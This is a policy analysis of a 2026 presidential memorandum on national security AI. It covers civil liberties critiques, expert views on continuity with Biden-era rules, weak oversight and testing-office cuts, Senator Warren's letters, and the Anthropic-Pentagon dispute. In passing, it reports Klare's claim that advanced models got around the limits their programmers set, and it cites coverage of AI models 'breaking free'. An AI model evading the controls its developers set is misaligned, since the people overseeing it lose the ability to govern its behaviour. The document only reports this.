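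Some of the memo's gaps predate it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, noted in 2024 that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. The memo does not either, so Trump removed nothing on that point. A footnote in Biden's framework said that the framework created no rights enforceable in court, and the memo's closing provisions say the same of the memo. The traveler in the example could not have sued the agency for ignoring the framework, and would probably never have learned of the ranking. The framework required agencies to tell people that AI had informed an adverse decision only when the decision concerned federal employment, such as eligibility for a job or access to classified information.

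Trump removed a set of internal checks that critics considered weak. It is hard to say how much protection they gave in practice. EPIC does not name a harmful system that the framework stopped, and the White House has not given an example of a useful one being delayed. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the minimum practices, so the practices became mandatory in April 2025, three months into Trump's term. They stayed mandatory for little more than a year, under an administration that disliked them.

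EPIC's position is nevertheless consistent, because a group can think a rule too weak and still object when the government repeals it without a stronger one ready. Patel warned in 2024 that the documents might not remain in force under a new administration. They lasted longer than that warning might have suggested, but Congress had never put them into law, so they depended on the president's continued support.

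### Citizens and noncitizens

EPIC also objects to the words "American citizens" in the accountability pillar, where Trump refers to rules "governing the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens". EPIC replies that constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy protections belong to "U.S. persons, including noncitizens", and that the executive branch has no authority to ignore them. In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" includes lawful permanent residents as well as citizens. EPIC's position on speech is broader. Its 2025 guide to presidential directives describes the First Amendment as protecting every person in the United States.

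EPIC is right about the law, but the memo does not contradict it. The phrase "American citizens" appears twice in the pillar. The first time, Trump requires the use of AI to be consistent with "civil liberties and protections afforded by the Constitution" and with laws safeguarding the privacy of American citizens. The phrase most naturally limits only the privacy laws, so the reference to the Constitution still includes whatever protection it gives noncitizens.

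Other parts of the White House memo support that reading. The assurance pillar requires AI systems to comply with "applicable laws", and the closing provisions require agencies to carry out the whole memo "consistent with applicable law". The ban on unlawful surveillance does not mention citizenship. Agencies still have to obey statutes that protect permanent residents, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, and a president cannot remove a constitutional right by leaving it out of a memorandum.

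Several accounts of the surveillance ban make it sound narrower than it is. The White House fact sheet promises that agencies will never conduct unlawful surveillance "against the American people", a phrase that does not appear in the memo, although the Associated Press attributed it to the memo. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described a ban on unlawful surveillance of US citizens. The officials who have to write the detailed rules could get the same impression as these journalists and specialists.

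The more realistic danger in the wording is that an agency drafting its privacy checks around "American citizens" might screen out citizens' records before analyzing a set of messages but leave in those of permanent residents. The law would still bind the agency, but its staff might not notice the violation, and the people affected might never find out. The governance policy could avoid the problem by using "U.S. persons" or "individuals" where the memo has "American citizens".

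The change is larger for foreigners abroad, who have far less protection under the Constitution. In NSM-25, Biden wrote that the government must protect "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". His framework also told agencies not to use AI in ways that violated international law obligations. Trump's memo does not mention human rights or international law, although its opening section refers to minimizing harm to civilians. US treaty obligations still apply, but the instruction to consider them when choosing and using AI is gone.

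### Other reactions

EPIC appears to be one of few civil liberties groups to have criticized the memo directly. The ACLU, the Brennan Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology had all commented on Biden's rules, but those comments don't show what they think of Trump's. The ACLU's closest statement came on June 10, five days after Trump signed the memo, when Hamadanchy testified at a "shadow hearing" for Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee. Hamadanchy never mentioned NSPM-11, but argued that security agencies use AI with "minimal transparency and weak or unenforceable accountability structures" and that recent reforms had largely left national security out.

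Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described NSM-25, Biden's memorandum, as a directive "centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards". That description overstates the contrast with Trump's memo. Justin Hendrix, the outlet's editor, wrote in Just Security in 2024 that a reader could forget, amid the appeals to principle, that the purpose of Biden's memorandum was to spread AI through every part of the military and intelligence bureaucracy. Hendrix counted eighteen mentions of civil liberties and twenty of privacy. Repeating these terms does not by itself protect anyone, and EPIC makes the same complaint about the assurances in NSPM-11.

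Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from EPIC. Klare saw the memo and the separate June 2 executive order as signs of a more cautious policy, and counted the testing requirement and the surveillance ban among the new restraints. The two judgments differ largely because Klare compared the memo with Trump's earlier directives, in which he directed officials to end Biden's AI regulations and treated AI development as a race with China, while EPIC compared it with Biden's framework. The memo can be stricter than Trump's first-year policy and still protect rights less fully than the rules it replaced.

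The surveillance ban's effect also depends on what the government considers lawful. Hamadanchy testified that federal agencies pay data brokers for location records they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to get such records from a phone company. Hamadanchy said the ACLU had obtained a legal analysis in which Homeland Security tries to distinguish purchased data from the data in that case. If the government's lawyers accept that distinction, an agency could use AI to trace the movements of millions of people and still consider itself compliant with Trump's ban. Biden's framework would not have prohibited the purchases either, but it would have required the agency to assess the AI system's risks in writing and test it before using the results to classify someone as a security threat.

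## The view that the text is sound but may not be followed

Some experts who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon largely accepted the wording of NSPM-11 but worried about how agencies would apply it. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, thinks military AI should be governed by keeping humans responsible and accountable for it, as experts in both parties have argued for years. Horowitz writes that if the whole administration took the memo's language on accountability seriously, that would be "a meaningful step" and consistent with NSM-25, but calls it "another question" whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

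Jack Shanahan had a similar view of the text. He founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Project Maven, an early program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he said he did not see the memo as "a dramatic break" and thought it emphasized the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. But he worried about haste. He supported moving fast, but thought that doing so without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

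Horowitz worries about respect for legal limits, and Shanahan about the quality of the testing. Either problem could occur without the other, because an administration could obey every law and still give troops a targeting aid that nobody had tested properly, or it could use a reliable, well-tested program to spy on its opponents.

### Continuity on paper

Anyone can check Horowitz's finding of "more continuity than change" by comparing the memorandum with the earlier policies. It holds for testing and command responsibility, but much less well for Biden's rules on prohibited uses and public reporting. Horowitz helped write the earlier policies and knows them well, but may also have some reason to think they have survived.

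Horowitz attributes two phrases to the memo that come from the White House fact sheet. One is the charge that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption", and the other describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the warfighter. The second error matters little, because Trump makes nearly the same point in the memo's opening section.

A larger difference is what commanders must answer for. Horowitz says they are responsible for ensuring that AI is used appropriately, but under the White House memo, commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting "these obligations", which most naturally means the rules in the same paragraph on speech, ideological bias, surveillance and constitutional rights. An officer who relied on a faulty program and struck the wrong building would be accountable under military law and other Pentagon policies, but the memo's accountability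 pillar does not clearly cover that case. The memo also defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", but names no one outside that line to judge what is lawful.

Horowitz and Shanahan's finding was also provisional, because the memorandum left most of the detailed rules to later documents. The more closely a later governance policy followed the civilian rules in M-25-21, the stronger their case for continuity would be.

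### Distrust of execution

Horowitz doubts that the administration will follow the memo because of its general attitude to limits on its power. The White House, Horowitz writes, has spent eighteen months showing its belief "that executive power has no constraints", and parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. Horowitz gives no example of an agency breaking the memo's rules, but the assessment came out only four days after Trump signed the memo, so an example was unlikely.

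Horowitz also makes a claim about the government's credibility, which could be true even if officials followed every rule. Companies that doubt the government's word on surveillance may refuse to sell to it, and Congress may withhold money for the same reason. Horowitz thinks a similar memo would have been received differently under an earlier president. That is probably right, but it means that someone who trusts Trump could accept everything Horowitz finds in the text and still reject the conclusion.

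According to Klare, the administration rethought its hands-off approach partly because advanced models had got around the limits their programmers set. That supports somewhat more confidence, since officials who fear that a model will disobey them have their own reasons to test it. That fear offers less protection against deliberate misuse, because a program that unlawfully tracks protesters may be doing exactly what officials want.

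The memo could also fail even if officials act in good faith. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration still had to put the policy into effect with each company, contract by contract. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's former chief technology officer, thought that the memo guides the officials who negotiate, but that its effect "depends on the contract you write". If a contract gives the government no right to examine a model after an update, government testers may be able to learn little about the new version.

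The best evidence about whether the rules are being followed would come from cases in which following them was difficult, such as an agency withdrawing a popular system after it failed a test, or a commander losing a post over unlawful surveillance. Systems in use with no test records, or officials refusing to show such records to Congress, would support Horowitz's fear. Most of this evidence would be in internal or classified files, so it matters who has a right to see them.

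### Who checks compliance

Every report that the White House memo expressly requires stays within the executive branch. Reports of waivers for disfavored suppliers go to the president's science adviser and national security adviser, though the memo doesn't expressly let either of them reverse a waiver. The strategy for AI risk management goes to those two advisers as well as the budget director and the national cyber director, all of whom answer to the president. The test methods go to the science adviser and the cyber director.

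These officials would see the general rules and the exceptions made for suppliers, but might not see how the systems performed. The public text does not require agencies to send anyone test results or reports of serious failures. The governance policy's reporting requirements could cover both, but Trump did not specify who should receive the reports.

One of the bodies writing that policy, the Committee on National Security Systems, does have power over individual agencies. Under the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-12* (2026), it can direct an agency head to take any lawful action needed to protect a national security system from an information security threat. If hackers tampered with an AI model, for example, the committee could order an agency to disconnect it. The power is poorly suited to cases where a model works as intended but its operators use it to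 monitor people without authority.

People harmed by such use cannot sue under the memo, and the classified annex may contain rules that the public never sees. This supports Horowitz's premise, because if people inside the system ignored the rules, the memo itself would give nobody outside the executive branch a way to find out or stop them. The Biden White House (2024) had accepted the same limits in NSM-25 and its framework, so they are not evidence of bad faith by this administration.

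The main reply is that other laws apply besides the memo. The National Security Act requires the president to ensure that illegal intelligence activities are reported promptly to the intelligence committees in Congress. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each agency, can investigate even if the memo doesn't mention them. Congressional committees can question officials, demand documents and withhold funding, and some routinely handle classified material.

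This reply answers the claim that nobody outside the White House can check the agencies, but it is a weaker answer to Horowitz, who doubts that officials will respect existing checks. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Committees also depend on their majorities to issue subpoenas, and in 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers. Inspectors general and committees still had their legal powers, but using them meant confronting the White House.

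### What agencies delivered by the deadlines

Four of the documents due in September and October relate most directly to oversight. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that agencies completed any of them.

| Document | Due | What the memo provides on publication | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Nothing | None found |
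| Classified annex | September 3 | Classified | None found |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | October 3 | Publication after White House review | None found |
| Standard methods for test and evaluation | October 3 | Publication after White House review, "where appropriate" | None found |

Despite that silence, agencies could have met both October deadlines by sending drafts to the White House, where officials might still be reviewing them. The annex could also be in force without any announcement. Congress could find out by asking for the documents or the dates agencies finished them.

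The missing governance policy is the most troubling of the four because other rules depend on it. The White House memo requires agencies to update their own policies "following the issuance" of the new guidance and sets no separate deadline. A late governance policy could therefore delay the rules that analysts and commanders follow daily. If it had still not come out by early December, the government had gone six months without a general replacement for NSM-25, twice as long as Trump planned. If the policy exists but is secret, agencies have their rules, but outsiders cannot judge whether those rules restore any of the protections Trump removed.

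The NSA shares responsibility for the test methods. As of November 19, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of the agency's renamed AI Security Center, listed developing and evaluating "security best practices" among the center's aims but mentioned no published methods. The page is a general introduction for outside partners, so the omission is only weak evidence that the methods were late.

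The Pentagon did issue other rules for AI during this period. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, described a 37-page instruction that took effect on September 8. It requires a human to review and approve any change AI makes to software functions critical to safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, put it through the same security tests as other code, and keep a record of the models they used.

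The instruction also requires Pentagon organizations to identify the risks of each AI-enabled capability, confirm before deployment that it performs well enough, and keep monitoring it in use. These requirements are firmer than the memo's own testing requirement. The instruction also calls for tools that can flag "unintended bias", which the memo's public text does not mention. These provisions are evidence that the Pentagon had not abandoned safeguards. But the instruction is mainly about software development, does not bind intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, and is not one of the documents Trump ordered in the memo.

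### The testing office's budget

Outsiders can also judge how seriously the administration takes testing by looking at its budget. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, to assess new weapons independently. The military services run many of the tests, and the office checks whether those tests are adequate and what they show. The Department of War's *RDT&E PROGRAMS (R-1)* (2026), an April budget document, requests $112.4 million for the office in fiscal year 2027. Congress provided $336.1 million for 2026, so the request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

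Over the same period, the Pentagon wants its total budget for research, development and testing to grow from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion. In 2026 the office received about 16 cents of every $100 in that budget. Under the request it would receive about 3 cents, assuming Congress also approves the larger total.

The office was already smaller because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered it in late May 2025 to drop work that the law did not require and to cut its staff by more than half. He argued that the office did "redundant, nonessential" work and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

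The effects of the cuts give Hegseth's critics the stronger case, though a smaller office could do the essential work faster if he was right about the duplication. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the cuts took 99 programs off the office's oversight list, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects in 2026. According to a summary by Legis1, GAO found that the office had less capacity to oversee testing of the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list. Some remaining staff took on programs outside their main expertise, and a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

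Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported GAO's concern that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and survived in combat. Shanahan gave a similar warning. Soldiers can often work around a known weakness, such as a sensor that does badly in fog, but not one that nobody has recorded.

The episode also shows that congressional oversight can establish what happened but may come too late to prevent it. A Senate committee requested the review that became GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) in a report accompanying the previous year's defense bill. Auditors briefed Congress in May 2026 and published their findings on June 30, more than a year after Hegseth's order and long after the office had lost the staff.

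In August the office removed all its public reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had written to Hegseth to demand an explanation. This letter is separate from Warren's June 8 letter about AI. The Pentagon defended the cuts by saying they would save money. The law still requires the office to report each year, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) had come out in March, signed by an official who was only performing the director's duties. The removal made it harder for the public and outside experts to check the office's findings.

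None of this shows that agencies broke the memo's rules. Hegseth cut the testing office's staff a year before Trump signed the memo, and the budget request came two months before. The memo never mentions the office, which works mainly on weapon programs and might never review an AI program that summarizes intelligence reports. The administration could also argue that it is building a better system for AI through the NSA and the planned test range. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon and would use some of the AI it helped to assess, while Congress set up the testing office to be independent of the programs it judges. Until the new system exists, cuts to the testing office make the promise of "rigorous" testing harder to believe.

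The two-thirds cut was still a proposal, and Congress does not always go along with plans to shrink the office. The August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a June 2025 USNI News report that the Pentagon would cut the office's budget by 80 percent. Congress nevertheless gave it only about 4 percent less for 2026 than for 2025. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four responsible House and Senate committees had marked up the administration's 2027 defense request by August 11, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would give the office a new task, checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If Congress approved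 both the bill and the requested cut, the office would have to do that work with a third of its 2026 budget.

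## What Senator Warren asked for, and what she was criticising

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent two sets of letters about AI before she challenged the Pentagon over its testing office in August. In the first, on June 8, 2026, she asked for a hearing with two cabinet secretaries. She was criticizing policies other than NSPM-11, which Trump had signed three days earlier, though some press coverage presented her request as a response to it. In the second, on July 6, she questioned the Pentagon and seven AI companies about matters much closer to the memo, but again didn't mention it.

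### The June 8 letter

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, addressed the June 8 letter to its Republican chairman, Tim Scott. The committee was about to hold a hearing on AI, and Nextgov's *Warren seeks admin leadership to testify on AI policy* reported that no administration officials were due to appear. In the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren asked Scott to hold another hearing "as soon as possible" with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. She gave four reasons.

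Warren began by writing that data centers were driving up household electricity bills, even though the White House had announced in March that AI companies had voluntarily agreed not to pass their power costs on to consumers. She wanted officials to explain why families were still paying those costs.

Her second complaint was about the June 2 executive order, in which Trump set up a government review of advanced AI models before their release. Warren thought the review would not protect the financial system from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because it was "entirely optional" and companies could ignore it when it became inconvenient. Bessent had reportedly played a leading role in drafting the order, so she wanted him to explain why he was giving the companies "a free pass" that, in her view, made Americans less safe. She also accused him of loosening financial rules in ways that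 left banks more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Warren next raised AI companies' debt. The companies planned to spend trillions of dollars on chips and data centers, and were borrowing more of the money through complex markets that outsiders find hard to follow. Bessent heads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. Warren asked him how he would prevent a crash and avoid a taxpayer bailout of the companies.

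Her last complaint was about Lutnick's department, which controls exports of advanced chips. On May 31 it had posted a notice that it would enforce a license requirement for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China. Warren cited a Bloomberg report that the notice pointed to a possible loophole, which may have let Chinese companies legally buy servers with Nvidia's best chips in most countries outside China.

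### How the letter became attached to NSPM-11

Neither the letter nor its footnotes mention NSPM-11, and neither does Warren's press release on the letter, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026). She probably had time to mention the memo, because she cited a Bloomberg article from June 5, the day Trump signed it.

Her choice of witnesses also suggests she had other subjects in mind. Most of the memo's orders went to defense and intelligence officials, and its addressees included the Treasury secretary but not the commerce secretary. Warren also sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which would have been a more natural place to demand a hearing on military AI.

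The summary of The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* went straight from the memo's push for faster adoption to Warren "demanding hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed", so someone who read only the summary would have thought she was attacking the memo. Further down, the article correctly linked her "free pass" remark to the voluntary review in the executive order. Nextgov kept her criticism separate from the memo, which it mentioned only as background.

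The confusion matters because the "free pass" criticism does not fit NSPM-11, which puts much more pressure on AI companies than the June 2 order does.

| | June 2 executive order | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Cybersecurity risks from new AI models | AI that military and intelligence agencies use |
| What it asks of AI companies | To let the government examine advanced models before release, if they choose | To accept that they cannot disable or secretly alter systems that US personnel depend on |
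| If a company refuses | No penalty in the order | Agencies must end its contracts if it shows a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memo |
| In Warren's June 8 letter | Criticized as optional | Not mentioned |

The memo and the order do overlap in one respect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the memo's partnerships to secure data centers and AI models as supporting the order's aims. Those partnerships are also voluntary, so Warren could have made the same objection to them.

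### How the voluntary review works

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the review. They first had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold. The NSA director then decides which models pass that threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

A company may ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government can choose those partners together. A bank or power company with early access could use the model to find weaknesses in its own software before criminals had a similar tool.

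Warren was right to call the review optional. Companies can decline to take part at any stage, and the order states that nothing in the section on reviews authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing an AI model. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if reviewers find a model dangerous. They could warn the company, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

The Congressional Research Service found that major developers might stay out, the threshold might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in government systems could also attract hackers. But companies that take part may get closer help with security from defense and civilian agencies, which gives them some reason to join even though the law doesn't require it.

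Warren's phrase "free pass" is harder to defend as a description of the administration's whole policy. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Kelley (2026) reported on June 16, in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, that more than 30 specialists had signed a letter against the restriction. They argued that it hurt the United States in international competition and that defenders needed the model to patch their networks.

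The suspension is evidence that the government could act forcefully against a company when it wanted to. But the June 2 order contains no rule for when it would do so, and Warren was asking for strict standards for everyone. By August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret safety measures, lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

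### Bessent's defense

Bessent had defended the order at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on June 3, five days before Warren's letter. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), he said it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". He had brought together executives from the AI laboratories and the largest banks, and said the banks were working on their own standards. He thought the banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them.

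This is a reasonable argument for relying on large banks, which have a lot to lose from an attack and can afford good defenses. It is weaker for smaller institutions. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, so its drafters evidently did not expect these institutions to manage alone.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, pressed Bessent on another voluntary part of the order, a clearinghouse that would collect reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Warner said a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30.

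Two reports give some support to Bessent's account. An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Warner could still be right, since he may have seen an earlier version.

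Warner was also more positive than Warren about the model review. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), he welcomed testing before release "on a collaborative basis" and strongly supported giving the NSA the lead. His committee had put a similar provision in each of its last three intelligence bills. He called the order a belated "course correction" after Trump had scrapped Biden's version. Both senators wanted more oversight of AI companies, but only Warren treated the voluntary review as a failure from the start.

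### The hearing on June 11 and the one Warren wanted

The Banking Committee held its planned hearing on June 11 without Bessent or Lutnick. Warren had also invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who refused. At the hearing, she repeated three complaints from her letter (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). She said residential electricity prices had risen more than 16 percent since Trump took office. She also warned that AI companies were borrowing from private credit funds that had themselves borrowed from banks, so a failure could spread through the financial system.

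Warren spoke about jobs and proposed a tax on AI to pay for education and apprenticeships. She also warned that China was developing AI weapons, but did not mention NSPM-11 or the June 2 order. One witness, Feith, a former member of Trump's National Security Council staff, told her he was "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China and endorsed three bills she had co-sponsored on chips and chipmaking equipment.

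The witnesses were less united when Warren asked whether they would support a bailout for AI companies. Two rejected the idea outright. Feith said some existing federal funds for chip manufacturing could be put to good use, and the fourth said he had not seen a particular proposal.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the additional hearing with Bessent. He testified before the committee in February, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott, Treasury Secretary Bessent Discuss Affordability at Annual Report Hearing* (2026), but that was four months before the order he was supposed to explain.

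Lutnick may meet part of Warren's request on December 17, when he is due to testify publicly about Nvidia. He agreed to testify after repeated negotiations, White House involvement and threats of a subpoena, according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. On December 3 the committee authorized Scott to subpoena him if he failed to appear, a vote that Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had pushed for. Senators are likely to ask Lutnick about reports that he delayed action on possible chip smuggling to China.

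Warren could not get a commitment on her own in June; getting one took a scandal around Huang and the anger of Republicans. Huang testified on the day of the subpoena vote. Warren accused him of endangering national security for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

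His admission supports Warren's general concern about chips reaching China, but not the exact claim in her June letter. That claim concerned a gap in the rules that may have let Chinese companies buy chips legally, whereas smuggling breaks existing rules. Lutnick could face questions about both. Warren's complaints about electricity, debt and the June 2 order fall outside the announced subject of his testimony.

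### The July 6 letters

Warren next wrote directly about military AI to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to seven of the eight companies that had agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. She had already written to the eighth, OpenAI, in March, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). MeriTalk reported that some of the networks hold information classified up to the secret level, and others hold more tightly restricted data.

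The Pentagon had published almost nothing about the terms of these agreements. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked ten questions, several with many parts, and requested answers by July 20, in unclassified form as far as possible. Among other things, she wanted to know:

- what each contract said, whether the terms were the same for every company, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic
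- why the department chose Reflection, which had not publicly released an AI model, and whether anyone had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives
- whether the military used AI to help select targets, how it checked the results, and whether it planned to use AI anywhere without human oversight
- whether it used AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, including location data bought from commercial suppliers
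- how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models before choosing one for a task

Warren (2026) asked the companies eleven questions, with the same deadline. She asked for the signed agreements and for each company's understanding of what the Pentagon could do with its products. She asked whether the agreements covered intelligence agencies such as the NSA and whether they barred support for immigration enforcement. She also asked what a company could see once its model was running on a classified network, where even employees with security clearances might not have access to the queries or answers.

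### Her objection to "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had said that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" of the companies' technology. Warren objected that this sets few limits, because the law leaves many uses unrestricted. She pointed out that no statute bans the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include personal information about Americans. The department could therefore use a company's model to search those datasets even if the company had agreed only to lawful uses.

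She was also concerned about who decides what is lawful. In her letter to the companies, Warren argued that the Pentagon could do as it liked as long as it had "a plausible case" that its conduct was not unlawful. She worried about surveillance at home because Trump had said the military would have a big role in fighting "the enemy from within" and had deployed troops to American cities. Her distrust of the administration resembles Horowitz's, but she was writing about contracts signed before NSPM-11 existed.

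Explicit prohibitions may not settle the matter either. Warren noted that experts had criticized the terms OpenAI published in February for their vague qualifications. One of those experts, the procurement specialist Tillipman, wrote that "the govt can drive a truck through" the terms. Warren therefore wanted the complete contracts rather than summaries of their safeguards.

Warren acknowledged, though, that nobody could assess the safeguards without the full text of those contracts, and she could not show that they permitted mass surveillance or weapons with little human control. Her strongest argument was therefore for disclosure. Even someone who thinks companies should not restrict lawful military operations could want Congress to know what the government had agreed to.

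The "any lawful use" policy predated the agreements and NSPM-11. In a March 23 letter to Hegseth, Warren traced it to his January 9 memo, which said the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted the standard. The policy was central to the dispute with Anthropic, which had wanted to keep contractual limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### NSPM-11 in the July letters

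Neither July letter mentions NSPM-11, even in its footnotes, although Trump had signed it a month earlier. The omission is most noticeable in the sixth question to Hegseth, where Warren asked whether the Pentagon planned to modify Directive 3000.09. Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to do so by September 3. Warren could have asked what the department intended to change, and whether the update would keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

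Warren also asked the companies, without naming the memo, whether they could prevent or end a particular military use if their safety staff thought it crossed a red line. She evidently regarded this power as a safeguard, but the memo's no-disable clause is meant to rule it out. A company that answered that it could stop the Pentagon from using its model would have reassured Warren and given officials a reason to rewrite its contract.

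It is unclear whether Hegseth or the companies answered Warren, by July 20 or later. They could have replied privately, and some of the information she wanted may be classified. She could not force them to reply, since senators in the minority cannot issue subpoenas by themselves.

### Other members of Congress

Few Democrats seem to have commented on NSPM-11 itself. There appear to be no public statements on it from Warner; Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a longtime critic of government surveillance; or Representatives Adam Smith of Washington and Sara Jacobs of California, who both sit on the House Armed Services Committee. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote a letter about the rules on autonomous weapons.

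Several lawmakers raised related problems. In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a closed briefing, mainly about Trump's own reported use of AI chatbots. They also cited the strike on the Iranian school, which killed 123 children, and an incident in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They feared the second mistake could have started a war with China. They argued that the public had a right to know if a chatbot's advice had caused the school strike, but did not claim to know that it had.

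Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes another letter, in which Democratic lawmakers told defense officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. They were concerned that this may have led to faulty operations. Critics of NSPM-11 argue similarly about its priorities, but the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI began well before Trump signed the memorandum.

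Warner came closest to addressing the memo's main dispute, but he did so before the memo came out. In March, he objected that the "any lawful use" standard created "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty for American companies" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). In his June 2 statement on the executive order, he warned that the administration might use its new testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan or legally questionable purposes. Three days later, NSPM-11's contract sanction gave officials a much more direct way to apply that pressure.

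## Whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI

Horowitz and Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the memo's rules for suppliers reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had sold its model Claude to the military on condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for anything the law allows. In March 2026 a federal judge wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Anthropic maintained Claude was not ready for those two uses, while the Pentagon maintained that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

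### How the dispute unfolded

Both limits had been in place for about two years before the Pentagon objected to them. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

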